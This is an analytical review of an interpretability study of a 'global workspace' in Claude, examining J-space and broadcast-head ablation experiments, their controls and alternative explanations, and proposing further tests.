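Researchers could switch off small groups of the heads and ask the model to use one concept in several ways, such as naming it, recalling a related fact and applying a new rule to it. They could also switch off half the heads and inject either one concept or two unrelated ones. Suppose this cut the rate at which the model reports a single concept from 0.5 to 0.3. If the heads act as a relay with spare capacity, the rate for each of two concepts should also fall by about two fifths. If they act as a store with limited capacity, it should fall further, because the two concepts now compete for less capacity.

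| Test | If the heads serve a workspace | If they only relay content on demand |
|---|---|---|
| One concept, several uses, small groups of heads off | All uses weaken together | Different groups support different uses |
| One or two concepts, half the heads off | Two concepts interfere more than before | Each concept loses about the same share |
| A concept injected at rising strength, heads on and then off | The J-space at the answer switches on abruptly, and loses the switch without the heads | The J-space at the answer rises gradually, and less steeply without the heads |
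| Readout at later positions that have no use for the concept | The concept appears there and fades without the heads | The concept rarely appears there, with or without the heads |

Interference between two concepts would not distinguish a workspace from working memory, because a working memory with only a few slots would show it too. Testing whether a concept can be read out at positions that don't need it would distinguish them better, because a workspace broadcasts its contents before they are needed, while a working memory need not make them available until then.

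## Which kinds of task suffer and which do not

If Claude has a global workspace, damage to it should impair flexible tasks and spare automatic ones. Gurnee and colleagues tested only a few behaviours with the broadcast heads switched off, so most of the evidence comes from ablating the J-space and swapping J-lens vectors. Those experiments show which tasks need nameable content, and they are evidence about the heads only to the extent that the heads deliver that content.

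### J-space ablation at three strengths

In the J-space ablation reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token position. For a single vector v of length 1, this replaces the activation h with

h′ = h − (h · v) v

where h · v measures how far the activation extends along v. The researchers compared light, medium and heavy versions, which differed in the band of layers they covered.

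The ablation skipped any J-lens vector whose token was among the intact model's ten most likely outputs. Without this exception, it could ruin an answer by making the model less likely to output the right word, even if the reasoning behind the answer was undamaged.

The intact model correctly answered nearly all of fifty questions with an unstated middle step, such as one about the animal that spins webs. Heavy ablation reduced its accuracy to near zero. The ablation disturbed predictions much less at most positions in documents that resemble pretraining text.

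The predictions that did change often depended on something the text implied but did not state. In one passage the model needed the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and in another it had to recognise whether the text was discussing an imaging technique as a diagnostic tool or as physics. The ablated model stayed fluent in these cases but chose a more generic continuation. By this measure, ordinary prediction is therefore mostly but not entirely automatic.

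### The fourteen-task battery

Gurnee and colleagues then tested the ablated model on fourteen tasks. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, counts twice because Claude solved the problems both with and without written reasoning. For comparison, the researchers tested the smaller Haiku 4.5 with no ablation.

| Task | What Claude has to do | Result of J-space ablation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose the answer to an exam question | Little or no change |
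| Odd-one-out | Pick the item that does not belong | Little or no change |
| Sentiment | Classify the feeling a text expresses | Little or no change |
| CoLA | Judge whether a sentence is acceptable English | Little or no change |
| SQuAD | Find the answer in a passage and copy it | Little or no change |
| Multi-hop questions | Answer through an unstated middle step | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| TriviaQA | Answer a trivia question | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
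| Analogy | Complete an analogy | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Caesar cipher | Decode text whose letters have been shifted along the alphabet | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Translation | Write a text in another language | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Summarisation | Write a shorter version of a text | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| Sonnets | Write a sonnet | Well below Haiku 4.5 |
| GSM8K, answer only | Give the answer directly | Falls more than with written reasoning |
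| GSM8K, with reasoning | Write out the steps, then the answer | Holds up substantially better |

The five tasks at the top held up even under heavy ablation. The researchers conclude that Claude can still parse, classify and extract text without its J-space, but struggles to form an abstract description of a context and write something that depends on it. To explain the GSM8K result, they suggest that written steps store intermediate results that Claude would otherwise have to hold in the J-space.

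A score below Haiku 4.5's indicates serious damage only on tasks where the two intact models differ a good deal. Suppose the larger model scores 95 and Haiku 93 on one task, and they score 90 and 50 on another. A loss of three points would put the larger model below Haiku on the first task, but it would have to lose more than forty on the second.

The tasks in the battery also differ in more than how flexible they are. Judging a sentence and writing a sonnet, for example, differ in length, difficulty and the kind of knowledge they require. A better comparison would keep the information the same and change only what Claude has to do with it.

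### The language of a passage

The researchers made this comparison with eight short passages, each in a language the text never named. Claude had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. While Claude processed the question, the researchers swapped the true language's J-lens vector with another language's.

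Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed both the language Claude named and its answers to questions that depended on the language. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the language, Claude gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. Across the eight passages, both kinds of answer followed the swap on essentially every trial. The swap had almost no effect on how Claude continued the passage or on whether it noticed an inserted French sentence.

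The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often in all four tasks, so its presence in the J-space does not show that a task uses it. Dehaene and colleagues consider the contrast consistent with their theory, because the swap affected deliberate answers but not routine prediction.

The two negative results are limited because the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens, so Claude could still read the language directly from the passage when continuing it. The results show that continuation does not follow the language represented in the J-space at the question, but they do not rule out that it uses J-space content within the passage.

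The language-switch test is even weaker, because the swap exchanges two values. If the activations carried signs of both Spanish and French, the swap would relabel each as the other and leave two languages, so Claude could still correctly answer "yes" even if it relied on the J-space. Setting both values to the same number would remove the mismatch more directly.

### The length of a line

The second experiment was about the character count that Claude uses to end a line in the right place. The researchers gave Claude eleven passages with lines of roughly equal length and asked it to continue the text, state the length of a line, or give the first letter of that number. Claude did well on all three tasks.

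In one passage, the correct count was 46. The J-lens readouts showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt when Claude only had to continue the text, but they showed numbers at twenty positions when it had to report the count. Numbers appeared at even more positions when Claude had to give the first letter of the count spelled out, although the answer was just "F".

The researchers then swapped every count in the forties for the corresponding count in the sixties, at every position. The reported length changed from 46 to 65 and the first letter changed from "F" to "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. The same pattern held across the eleven passages.

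There were no counts in the J-space during ordinary continuation, so the swap had almost nothing to act on and unsurprisingly did not move the line breaks. Claude still broke the lines correctly without any readable count, so it must have tracked the length in some other form.

This experiment addresses part of what the language experiment left open, because the swap here covered the whole prompt. The language experiment also strengthens this one, because its swapped content was present in all four tasks. Together they support the claim that routine continuation can use information without taking it from the J-space, although neither establishes it alone.

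### Information with and without a label

Readouts from other tasks show the same division. The researchers gave Claude the same passages and asked it either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text, such as its tense or dialect. Claude had to use the property to predict the next word, and its predictions were consistent with that property. For example, it predicted "colour" in a passage with British spelling. But the property's name rarely appeared in the J-lens readouts unless the researchers asked for it.

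A further experiment separated the label from the underlying information. When the researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" became more prominent in the J-lens readout. They also took a direction that distinguishes real Python from other code and removed its J-space component. The instruction barely affected the measurement along the remaining direction.

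The researchers repeated this with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, using 24 stimuli for each of the four properties. The instruction typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations but left the other measure within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Real examples of the property moved that measure by three to six. A past-tense sentence could score high on that measure while "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. Claude can therefore represent a property of a text without labelling it in the J-space, and can label a property that the text does not have.

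### Whether answer format explains the pattern

The battery results may have a simpler explanation than a workspace. Claude chooses from a few options or copies words from a passage in most of the spared tasks, but has to produce its own answer in most of the tasks that suffer. The ablation might weaken Claude's knowledge about equally across all the tasks, with the damage showing more clearly in open-ended ones.

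A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose Claude scores every candidate answer and picks the one with the highest score. Each score includes independent, normally distributed noise, and on average the right answer scores 5 standard deviations above each wrong one. Claude is then right about 95% of the time with 1,000 candidates and about 99.9% of the time with four.

In this statistical model, if ablation reduces the right answer's advantage from 5 standard deviations to 3, accuracy falls to about 41% on an open question with 1,000 candidate answers but only to about 96% on a multiple-choice question with four. The difference may be smaller in practice because real answer options are often chosen to be tempting. Even so, a stable MMLU score does not prove that the underlying knowledge is intact.

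Errors can also accumulate in long answers, such as translations, summaries and sonnets. If an ablated model has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake at each token, it has only about a 36% chance of producing fifty tokens without one.

The rule that spares likely outputs could widen the gap further. In a four-option question, all four option letters may be among the ten most likely outputs, so the rule would protect their J-lens vectors when Claude answers. In a long answer, the rule protects the likely next words but not a word that Claude plans to use several tokens later.

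However, several results do not fit an explanation based only on format:

- Written reasoning gives Claude more tokens in which to make mistakes, yet it makes GSM8K scores more robust to the ablation. The final answer is the same number either way.
- In the language experiment, continuing a passage is open-ended writing, and the swap leaves it unchanged. In the line-length experiment, the answer to the first-letter question is a single letter, and the swap changes it.
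- Claude can still write coherent short stories after a J-space ablation, with only a slight fall in quality. That ablation covered only the early workspace layers, so it is not a fair comparison with the sonnets, but it shows that long answers do not always collapse.
- In the test where Claude had to name an implied concept or avoid it, both instructions called for one word from the same category, yet early ablation impaired only avoidance. The result covers 63 items that the intact model handled correctly in both versions.

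These results make it unlikely that format accounts for all the selectivity. Most of them come from swaps or from ablations of a different kind, so they do not show how much format contributes to the selectivity in the battery. Researchers could measure this by giving Claude the same questions in two formats, removing the options from MMLU questions that make sense without them and offering the correct answer alongside three wrong ones for each TriviaQA question. If format matters most, the MMLU score should fall under ablation and the TriviaQA score should recover.

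### The difficulty with TriviaQA

The TriviaQA result fits least easily with the division between flexible and automatic tasks. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and ablation reduces Claude's score to well below that of Haiku 4.5. But Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the processes that do not need the J-space, and they explain the stable score on MMLU partly by saying that tasks like MMLU can rely on recall.

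The answer-format explanation fits both results well, because MMLU supplies the possible answers and TriviaQA does not. A defender of the workspace could reply that TriviaQA is less like simple recall than it appears, because trivia questions often describe their answer through several clues. A question about a composer might mention a birthplace, an opera and a famous pupil, and Claude would have to combine them before retrieving the name.

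If this reply is right, the ablated model should still answer questions with a single direct clue but fail on those that combine several clues. Researchers could check this with the existing data. They would have to compare questions that are equally easy for the intact model, because questions with several clues may also be harder for other reasons.

An even simpler test would add a one-step version of each multi-hop question. Researchers could ask Claude both "How many legs does a spider have?" and the same question about the animal that spins webs. The answer and its format are the same, and the only difference is the unstated middle step. If heavy ablation ruined Claude's answers to the indirect questions but not the direct ones, that would support the researchers' account much more clearly than the comparison between MMLU and TriviaQA does.

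### What separates flexible from automatic

The trouble with TriviaQA suggests that it is hard to tell in advance whether a task is flexible. The researchers suggest that Claude needs the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whichever circuit the context requires, but they acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks involve this.

They also suggest that automatic processing in a language model could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space. That definition may be useful, but it makes the prediction that automatic tasks survive J-space ablation impossible to test, because any task that survives counts as automatic. A fair test needs a separate measure of flexibility, chosen before the ablation.

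*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* suggests one possible measure, the number of intermediate results a task requires. It describes a language model's computation as a graph in which each node is a concept and simple operations combine concepts into new ones. The simplest computations go from input to output in one step, while a problem such as (3 + 4) × 2 needs an intermediate node for the 7. Researchers could test whether ablation does more damage to tasks that need more of these intermediate results.

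This would explain the failure on multi-hop questions and the benefit of written reasoning without a workspace. But the number of steps cannot be the whole explanation. Claude needs to know a line's length to break it in the right place, and that length is also an intermediate result, but it does not appear in the J-space during ordinary continuation. It seems to matter that a question about the length could require any of several further operations, while breaking a line requires only one.

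Some tasks are hard to classify as a whole because they combine an automatic step with later steps that use the J-space. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the researchers found no causal role for the J-lens vectors of 4 and 17, so Claude seems to do the first addition outside the J-space. The sum, 21, does have a causal role there, since swapping it for 63 substantially raised the probability of the answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. They also found the concept "doubled" there, and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer from 49 to 70.

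Practice offers another way to test the distinction, since people can learn to do a deliberate task automatically by repeating it often enough. Researchers could train a model on an unfamiliar rule and ablate the J-space at intervals during training. On the workspace account, performance should depend less on the J-space as the rule becomes routine. Using the same questions each time would keep the answer format constant.

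### Results from smaller models

The selectivity may not extend to smaller models. *JLence*, a replication project on GitHub, tested Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reproduced several J-lens results, including swaps that changed a country's capital, language and continent together, but it did not reproduce the selective damage.

In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing J-space directions lowered performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, while removing a random set of directions lowered it by 31.8%. On automatic tasks, performance fell by 17.4% with the J-space directions removed and by 42.9% with the random set removed. The developer concludes that the ablation was not selective, because it harmed reasoning about as much as the random control did.

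The results partly favour the workspace account. Removing J-space directions harmed reasoning more than automatic tasks, while removing random directions harmed automatic tasks more. But the reasoning scores under the two conditions differ by less than four percentage points, so the results are not good evidence of a double dissociation.

The swap from Spanish to French was a clearer failure. It changed the answer when the model had to name the language, but it also made the model continue the passage in fluent French. In the Gemma model, agreement with the original continuation fell from 100% to 24%. In these smaller models, the language concept seems to control routine writing as well as explicit answers about the language.

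Another difference is that *JLence* removed the same forty directions from Gemma on every input, whereas the Claude experiment removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position. A second method, used on the Qwen models, selected active vectors for each input, but it also failed to impair reasoning selectively. The developer suggests that selectivity may require a much larger model. Applying the same procedure to several sizes of one model family would test this.

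### What remains untested for the broadcast heads

Only two behaviours, ordinary prediction and the use of experiential language, have results for both J-space ablation and broadcast-head ablation. The appendices to the Claude study contain no other task results for broadcast-head ablation. The table also includes the story-writing test and the injected-thought test, which the researchers ran separately from the battery.

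| Type of task | J-space ablation | Broadcast-head ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting ordinary text | Most predictions change little | Top prediction changes at 5% of positions |
| Choosing or classifying (MMLU, odd-one-out, sentiment, CoLA) | Little or no change | Not reported |
| Copying an answer from a passage (SQuAD) | Little or no change | Not reported |
| Recalling a fact without options (TriviaQA) | Well below Haiku 4.5 | Not reported |
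| Answering through an unstated step | Near zero under heavy ablation | Not reported |
| Solving school mathematics problems | More robust with written reasoning | Not reported |
| Analogies and ciphers | Well below Haiku 4.5 | Not reported |
| Translation, summaries and sonnets | Well below Haiku 4.5 | Not reported |
| Writing short stories | Quality falls slightly | Not reported |
| Using experiential language | Sharp fall | About a third of that fall |
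| Naming an injected concept | Not reported | Rate falls from 0.54 to 0.09 |

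## Whether the controls rule out general damage

The case that ablating broadcast heads has selective effects depends on a comparison with ablating random heads. The random sets contained the same number of heads in the same layers, so neither number nor depth can explain why ablating them did less harm. But the broadcast heads might still matter more than most heads to everything Claude does, and reports of injected thoughts might fail first because they are fragile.

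### Two effects of similar relative size

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* concludes that the broadcast heads work on the J-space and influence the output only indirectly, because ablating them changed the J-lens readouts a lot and the predictions only a little. Relative to the control, however, the two effects are nearly the same size. Ablating the broadcast heads led to about 2.4 times the loss of J-lens tokens (0.33 against 0.14) and changed about 2.5 times as many predictions (5% against 2%).

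If the heads acted mainly on the J-space, the ratio for J-lens tokens should be clearly larger than the ratio for predictions. The unrounded figures might show this, since the ratio for predictions could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7, while the ratio for tokens is between about 2.2 and 2.5. But the rounded figures are equally consistent with heads that have about two and a half times the effect of random heads on everything.

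The conclusion therefore rests on absolute sizes, which can't be compared across the two scales. Suppose a model's top token leads the runner-up by 2 points, while the tokens around 25th place are 0.05 points apart. A disturbance of 0.2 points would reorder those lower tokens but leave the top token in place. The J-lens figures also come from the most affected layers, whereas the prediction figures come from the output, where later layers may have repaired some of the damage.

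The same experiment allows a fairer comparison, because Gurnee and colleagues measured the loss of J-lens tokens at every layer. In the last few layers, the J-lens readout converges on the model's next-token prediction, so the loss there measures damage to the output on the same scale as damage to the J-space. If ablating the broadcast heads does 2.4 times as much harm as ablating random heads in the middle of the network but only slightly more at the end, the broadcast heads affect the J-space disproportionately. If the ratio stays near 2.4 throughout, they are more influential in general.

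The comparison between reports and predictions is much stronger evidence of selectivity. Ablating random heads did not lower the rate of correct reports, so the loss from ablating broadcast heads is not a small multiple of the loss from ablating random heads.

An equal loss across all behaviours cannot explain the result either. The odds of a correct report fell about twelvefold, from 0.54/0.46 (about 1.17) to 0.09/0.91 (about 0.10). If the ablation also divided the odds of Claude's top prediction by twelve at every position, and left the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged, the top prediction would change wherever it had been less than twelve times as likely as the runner-up. In ordinary text, several words could often come next, so this would happen at far more than 5% of positions.

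General damage could still explain the results if reports and predictions draw on the same resource but reports need more of it. Ablating random heads might remove too little of the resource to affect reports, while ablating the broadcast heads removes enough to ruin them. Testing this requires a control ablation that does more damage than ablating the random heads did.

### What the random heads leave unmatched

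The control does not match the random heads to the broadcast heads by output size. Because gain divides out the overall size of a head's weights, the selection does not automatically favour heads with large outputs, but it does not make the two groups' outputs equal either. If the broadcast heads together added a vector of length 6 to the residual stream at a typical position and the random heads added one of length 2, zeroing the broadcast heads would disturb the stream three times as much.

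Gurnee and colleagues used stricter controls for J-space ablation. When they tested its effect on experiential language, they matched the size of each control disturbance to that of the J-space ablation at the same layer and token position. Some controls weakened the activation along directions taken from Claude's activations on unrelated text, and one version first removed the J-space components of those directions. Others used sparse autoencoder features, including a version that used only the half of the features least aligned with the J-space. These controls remove real content with a disturbance of the same size, so they test whether the kind of content matters. The researchers describe no equivalent controls for the heads.

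Heads with equally large outputs might still differ in influence, because the MLP blocks in the workspace layers amplify J-lens vectors roughly ten times as much as random directions. A deflationist could call this general importance, while a workspace theorist could say that the amplification helps make a broadcast effective. Matching the heads on total downstream influence would therefore remove some of the effect that the theory predicts, whereas matching them on output size would not.

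The random draws also give little information about rare, critical heads. In a model with 50 workspace layers of 64 heads each, if all 32 broadcast heads lie in the first 25 layers, a matched random set contains about 2% of the heads in those layers. If three heads in those layers were each essential for reports, five random sets would have about a 74% chance (0.98¹⁵) of missing all three. Five harmless random ablations therefore show that typical heads matter little to reports, but they are weaker evidence that the broadcast heads are the only important ones.

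The small number of random draws also limits what ranking the sets by damage can show. If the broadcast set were just another random set, it would have a one-in-six chance of doing the most damage. The fall in reports is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but more draws would help test whether the smaller difference in predictions is due to chance.

Overlap between a control set and the target set can mislead in the other direction, by making the control look more harmful. This is a minor concern here, because a random set of 32 in the example above would contain fewer than one broadcast head on average. It matters more for larger groups. In a model with 144 heads, a random control for a group of 30 would contain about six of the same heads on average, so ablating it would partly repeat the target ablation.

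### Controls that match the damage

The most direct control would ablate enough random heads to change 5% of Claude's predictions, matching the harm from ablating broadcast heads, and then measure Claude's reports. If damage is proportional to the number of heads, this would take about 2.5 times as many random heads as broadcast heads, or 80 in a model with 32 broadcast heads. A report score that stayed near 0.54 would show that this much damage to prediction does not by itself ruin the reports. If the score fell to about 0.09, most of the evidence for selectivity would be lost.

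Gurnee and colleagues used the same rule to select heads for five populations besides the J-lens vectors, but they report ablating only the heads selected for the J-lens vectors. Several of the other sets would provide more useful controls. Ablating the heads selected for the rotated J-lens vectors would show what the selection procedure does when the directions have no meaning in the model. Ablating those selected for neuron outputs, or for autoencoder features with middling J-space alignment, would show the effect of removing heads that carry other content. The heads selected for the most J-space-aligned features are less suitable because they probably overlap with the broadcast heads.

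| Control | What it holds equal | Result that would suggest general damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads added until 5% of predictions change | Harm to prediction | Reports fall about as far |
| Other heads with equally large outputs | Size of the disturbance | Reports fall about as far |
| Heads selected for neuron outputs or rotated vectors | Selection rule | Reports fall about as far |
| Heads with high influence on later layers but low label preservation | Influence on later layers | Reports fall about as far |
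| The next 1% of heads by broadcast score | Nothing exactly, but tests whether harm tracks the score | Harm does not decline as the score falls |

For the control based on influence, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* offers a way to estimate from the weights how readily later components read what a head writes. If W is the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream and R the matrix through which another reads from it, their coupling coefficient is

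C = ‖RW‖ ÷ (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

The double bars denote a matrix's overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. C is high when the reader responds most strongly to the directions that carry most of the writer's output. For a randomly oriented pair, C² averages exactly one divided by the number of dimensions in the residual stream, which gives a baseline for every type of connection. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs in the mapped models are coupled either much more strongly or much more weakly than this baseline.

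So heads in the same layer can differ greatly in how many later components can readily use their output, and matching by layer does not control for this. Researchers could choose control heads that are coupled to later layers as strongly as the broadcast heads are but do not copy nameable concepts faithfully. The coefficient describes which connections the weights permit, so researchers would still have to check how much the heads write on real text.

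### Heads chosen and tested with the same vectors

Gurnee and colleagues chose the broadcast heads for copying J-lens vectors, and then tested them by injecting J-lens vectors. The test is still informative, because a head's OV circuit shows what it would copy from a position it attends to, but not whether it attends there, and other heads could have delivered enough of the injected vector for Claude to name it. The ablation showed that the other heads did not deliver enough in this test.

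The injected-thought test matches the criterion used to select the heads, which makes a large effect much more likely. Suppose someone selected heads for copying an arbitrary set of directions, injected those directions early in a text, and measured a later behaviour that depended on them. Removing the heads that copy best should impair that behaviour whether or not the directions belonged to a workspace. The test is therefore better evidence of how J-lens vectors travel than of whether they travel in a special way.

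One remedy is to select one set of heads for J-lens vectors and another for directions outside the J-space, then inject vectors of each kind with each set switched off. If each ablation blocked only its own kind of vector, carrying content through a few specialised heads would be an ordinary feature of the model. If only the J-lens vectors depended on a small set of heads, that would support the claim that they have a privileged relay. Since directions outside the J-space seldom produce verbal reports, researchers would have to test whether they reached later positions with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect them in the activations.

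Another remedy is to use concepts that the researchers have not injected. Claude could read a passage that implies France without naming it, then answer a question about the country several sentences later. The researchers would not have to choose a vector, so the test would not favour heads that copy J-lens vectors. They would still have to check that Claude did not work out the country again from the passage when it reached the question.

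The choice of task matters too. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help Pythia models tell apart two senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They found heads that attended strongly from the noun to the word that settles its meaning. But that word always came immediately before the noun, so a head that always attends to the previous token would have seemed to be resolving the ambiguity.

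Rivière and Trott subtracted each head's general tendency to attend to the previous token, put words such as "kind of" between the clue and the word it clarifies, and replaced adjective clues with verbs. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads' apparent specialisation was not very robust to these changes. In the 410-million-parameter model, several heads continued to attend to the clue. Yet ablating the chosen heads impaired performance more clearly in the smaller model. A large ablation effect is therefore a poor guide to how specialised a head is, because it may also reflect how few alternatives the model has.

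The broadcast heads may have a simpler function, which is to retrieve any information from the user's message. To test this, researchers could ask Claude to repeat a particular word that the user wrote, with the same prefilled opening and the same distance between the word and the answer as in the injected-thought test. If the workspace account is right, Claude should still be able to do this without its broadcast heads, because copying a visible word is routine. If Claude failed, the loss of injected-thought reports could be part of a general failure of retrieval.

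### When other heads take over

An ablation shows how a model behaves without a component, which may differ from what the component contributed while it was there. If other heads make up for the loss, the measured effect is

observed loss = direct loss − compensation

Some compensation comes from heads that were already delivering the same information, and some comes from later heads that write more, or write something different, because the ablation changed their input. Both happen within a single forward pass, without retraining. Broadcast heads lie mostly in the first half of the workspace layers, so many later heads could respond to their absence.

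A small effect is therefore ambiguous. Broadcast-head ablation may have changed only 5% of predictions because ordinary prediction rarely uses these heads, or because it uses them constantly but other heads can take over. Suppose that reports and predictions both get 60 points of their performance from the broadcast heads. If other heads restore 55 points for predictions and 10 for reports after ablation, the measured losses are 5 points for predictions and 50 for reports. The model would then seem to use the broadcast heads mainly for reports, although both behaviours rely on them equally.

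Training could plausibly give ordinary text prediction more backup than the task of naming a vector that a researcher has added to the activations. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, so it can develop arrangements of heads that make its predictions more robust. Pretraining would hardly ever exercise the naming task, which might therefore depend on one narrow route because the model has had little training on it, rather than because the task needs a workspace.

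The size of the ablated group affects the result, as induction heads show. The communication map groups heads into communities by how strongly their weights connect them. One community contains all five known induction heads and two of three heads that previous research had linked to copying names. Ablating the whole community removed 94.7% of the model's in-context copying, its ability to repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. But when only the five strongest induction heads were ablated in the larger GPT-2 models, other heads partly compensated. Someone who ablated only those five could greatly underestimate how much the model depends on induction heads.

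Removing the directions that the heads use can have an even larger effect. The same study pooled the coupling coefficients of every head to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, then deleted it in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This removed 82% to 96% of their ability to copy by induction. Backup heads can't compensate if they depend on the same two dimensions.

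The difference between ablating heads and ablating directions may be one reason why switching off the broadcast heads reproduced only a third of the fall in experiential language. With the broadcast heads off, the other 99% of heads in the workspace layers could still deliver some of the content. If so, the effect of removing the heads understates how much experiential language depends on relaying content. The content may also have come from computation at the later position, in which case compensation by other heads would explain little of the shortfall.

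Researchers could reduce the ambiguity by recording the output of every other head in an intact run and holding those outputs fixed while they zero the broadcast heads. The other heads then couldn't compensate for the missing ones. If many more than 5% of predictions changed, ordinary prediction would depend on the broadcast heads more than the simple ablation suggests. Fixing the outputs also stops later heads from passing on the damage, so this test would have to supplement the normal ablation.

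Setting a head to zero can also make it look more important than it is, because the unnatural value may do more harm than just removing the information the head carried. Compensation has the opposite effect, but the two errors may not cancel out or affect reports and predictions equally.

### Damage that takes several heads

A random set of heads is also a weak control for a set chosen by function, because heads can back each other up. Suppose five heads can substitute for one another, so a behaviour fails only when all five are off. If a random ablation removes 2% of the heads in each layer and the five heads lie in different layers, it removes all five about three times in a billion. A set of heads selected for a shared property could easily include all five. A functional group can therefore do much more damage than a random set, even if its heads are individually no more important.

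*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for such groups by trying to make models produce speech that resembled aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury. In Broca's aphasia speech is fragmented and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. The researchers asked models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They scored the answers with a classifier trained on transcripts of people with and without aphasia. The classifier also had a category for "model scrambles", such as endless loops and stray brackets, so that a general breakdown would not count as aphasia.

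The researchers first zeroed each head alone, at every token position, and ranked the heads by how likely the classifier was to assign the resulting answer to the target category. They then zeroed heads cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, until that probability exceeded 0.5. Finally, they restored every head they could while keeping the probability above 0.5. Across seven models, two tasks and three target categories, the method succeeded in 38 of 42 cases. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the lesioned models' answers.

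No head in a multi-head lesion is enough by itself, because the search would then have stopped after the first head. Each head that remains in the lesion is still necessary, because restoring it brings the probability back to 0.5 or below. Testing heads one at a time would miss such a group, and so would nearly every random draw.

The same pruning could show whether most of Claude's broadcast heads contribute to the effect or only a few. Gurnee and colleagues report what happens when all of them are off, which doesn't settle this. Researchers could restore the heads one by one for as long as Claude's reports remained impaired. If nearly every head proved necessary, or if removing the heads with the highest broadcast scores caused most of the impairment, that would support the idea that the reports depend on copying concepts. If removing three heads with unremarkable scores accounted for the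 whole effect, some other property of those heads might explain it.

Another check, suggested by the category for scrambled output, is to look at Claude's wrong answers when it fails to name the injected concept. These could show what kind of failure occurred, and examining them needs no new ablation. With no injection, Claude's most likely answer is "elephant". If Claude without its broadcast heads also tends to say "elephant", it is behaving as though the concept never arrived. If it produces fragments or words that do not fit the sentence, the ablation has probably disrupted the answer itself.

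With enough candidate groups and a classifier to guide the search, researchers in the aphasia study found a selective lesion for almost every target they chose. The existence of a selective lesion is therefore weak evidence about how a model is organised. The effects of the study's head lesions were also constrained by the speech used to train the classifier. Gurnee and colleagues chose their heads before measuring any behaviour, so their result is better evidence than an equally selective lesion found by trial and error.

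### The missing double dissociation

Reports may simply need more of a resource that predictions also use. A double dissociation would rule out this explanation. It would require a second set of heads whose removal damages routine behaviour more than broadcast-head ablation does, but leaves reports of injected thoughts intact. Random heads don't meet this requirement, because ablating them harms predictions less than ablating the broadcast heads does. Nobody has reported a double dissociation for the broadcast heads, although ablating concept copiers and token copiers in Llama-2-7b produces one.

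Line length is a promising behaviour to test because Claude can end lines in the right place without any readable count in its J-space, but needs information from earlier lines to do so. Researchers could find the directions that encode this information, select the heads that carry them to later positions, and switch those heads off. Suppose Claude then broke lines in the wrong places but still named injected concepts, while ablating the broadcast heads stopped it naming the concepts but left its line breaks intact. Differences in difficulty could not explain both results. Nor could a general failure of retrieval, since both behaviours involve carrying information forward.

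The closest existing result comes from a test in which Claude has to either name an implied concept or avoid naming it. Removing the concept's J-lens vector early harmed avoidance, and removing it late harmed naming. Although early and late removal harmed different tasks, the tasks are not independent measures, because anything that makes Claude less likely to say a word will harm naming and help avoidance.

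That experiment has a better control than the head ablation. Gurnee and colleagues included only items on which Claude performed both tasks well, so almost any disturbance, or even chance variation, could have lowered its scores. To check for this, they suppressed the J-lens vector of a different concept from the same category by an equal amount. This increased failures of avoidance only slightly, and much less than removing the implied concept did. The control matched the size, location and type of the disturbance, so the larger effect must depend on which concept they removed. But the experiment concerns one vector at different depths and does not show what the broadcast heads do.

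Even a clean double dissociation would not show that two behaviours use separate mechanisms. In the aphasia study, the Broca's and Wernicke's lesions produced contrasting symptoms despite considerable overlap in the heads they ablated. The same heads can therefore contribute to different failures, depending on which other heads are ablated with them.

### What a lesion leaves unexplained

A well-known experiment on a computer chip shows that a selective lesion can be misleading. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. Because engineers designed the chip, the researchers could check each method's conclusions against how it works. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and tested whether the chip could still start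 three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. For some of the remaining transistors, removal stopped only one game. Each of these performs part of a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, on which that game happened to depend and the others did not. A researcher who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that it contained transistors dedicated to Donkey Kong.

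Broadcast-head ablation has a similar weakness, because Gurnee and colleagues measured its effect on only three kinds of behaviour. With so few to compare, a set of heads can easily look specific. Testing more behaviours would help with this, but further random draws would not.

Unlike Jonas and Kording's imagined researcher, however, Gurnee and colleagues did not have to infer what the parts do from the behaviour that failed. They had independent evidence, because they selected the heads by calculating from the weights which ones copy nameable concepts. But copying a concept may be as basic an operation for a language model as adding two digits is for a processor. Knowing that a head copies concepts does not show whether it belongs to a workspace, just as finding an adder in a chip would not show which game the chip was running.

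## Whether the lost behaviour depended on the relayed content

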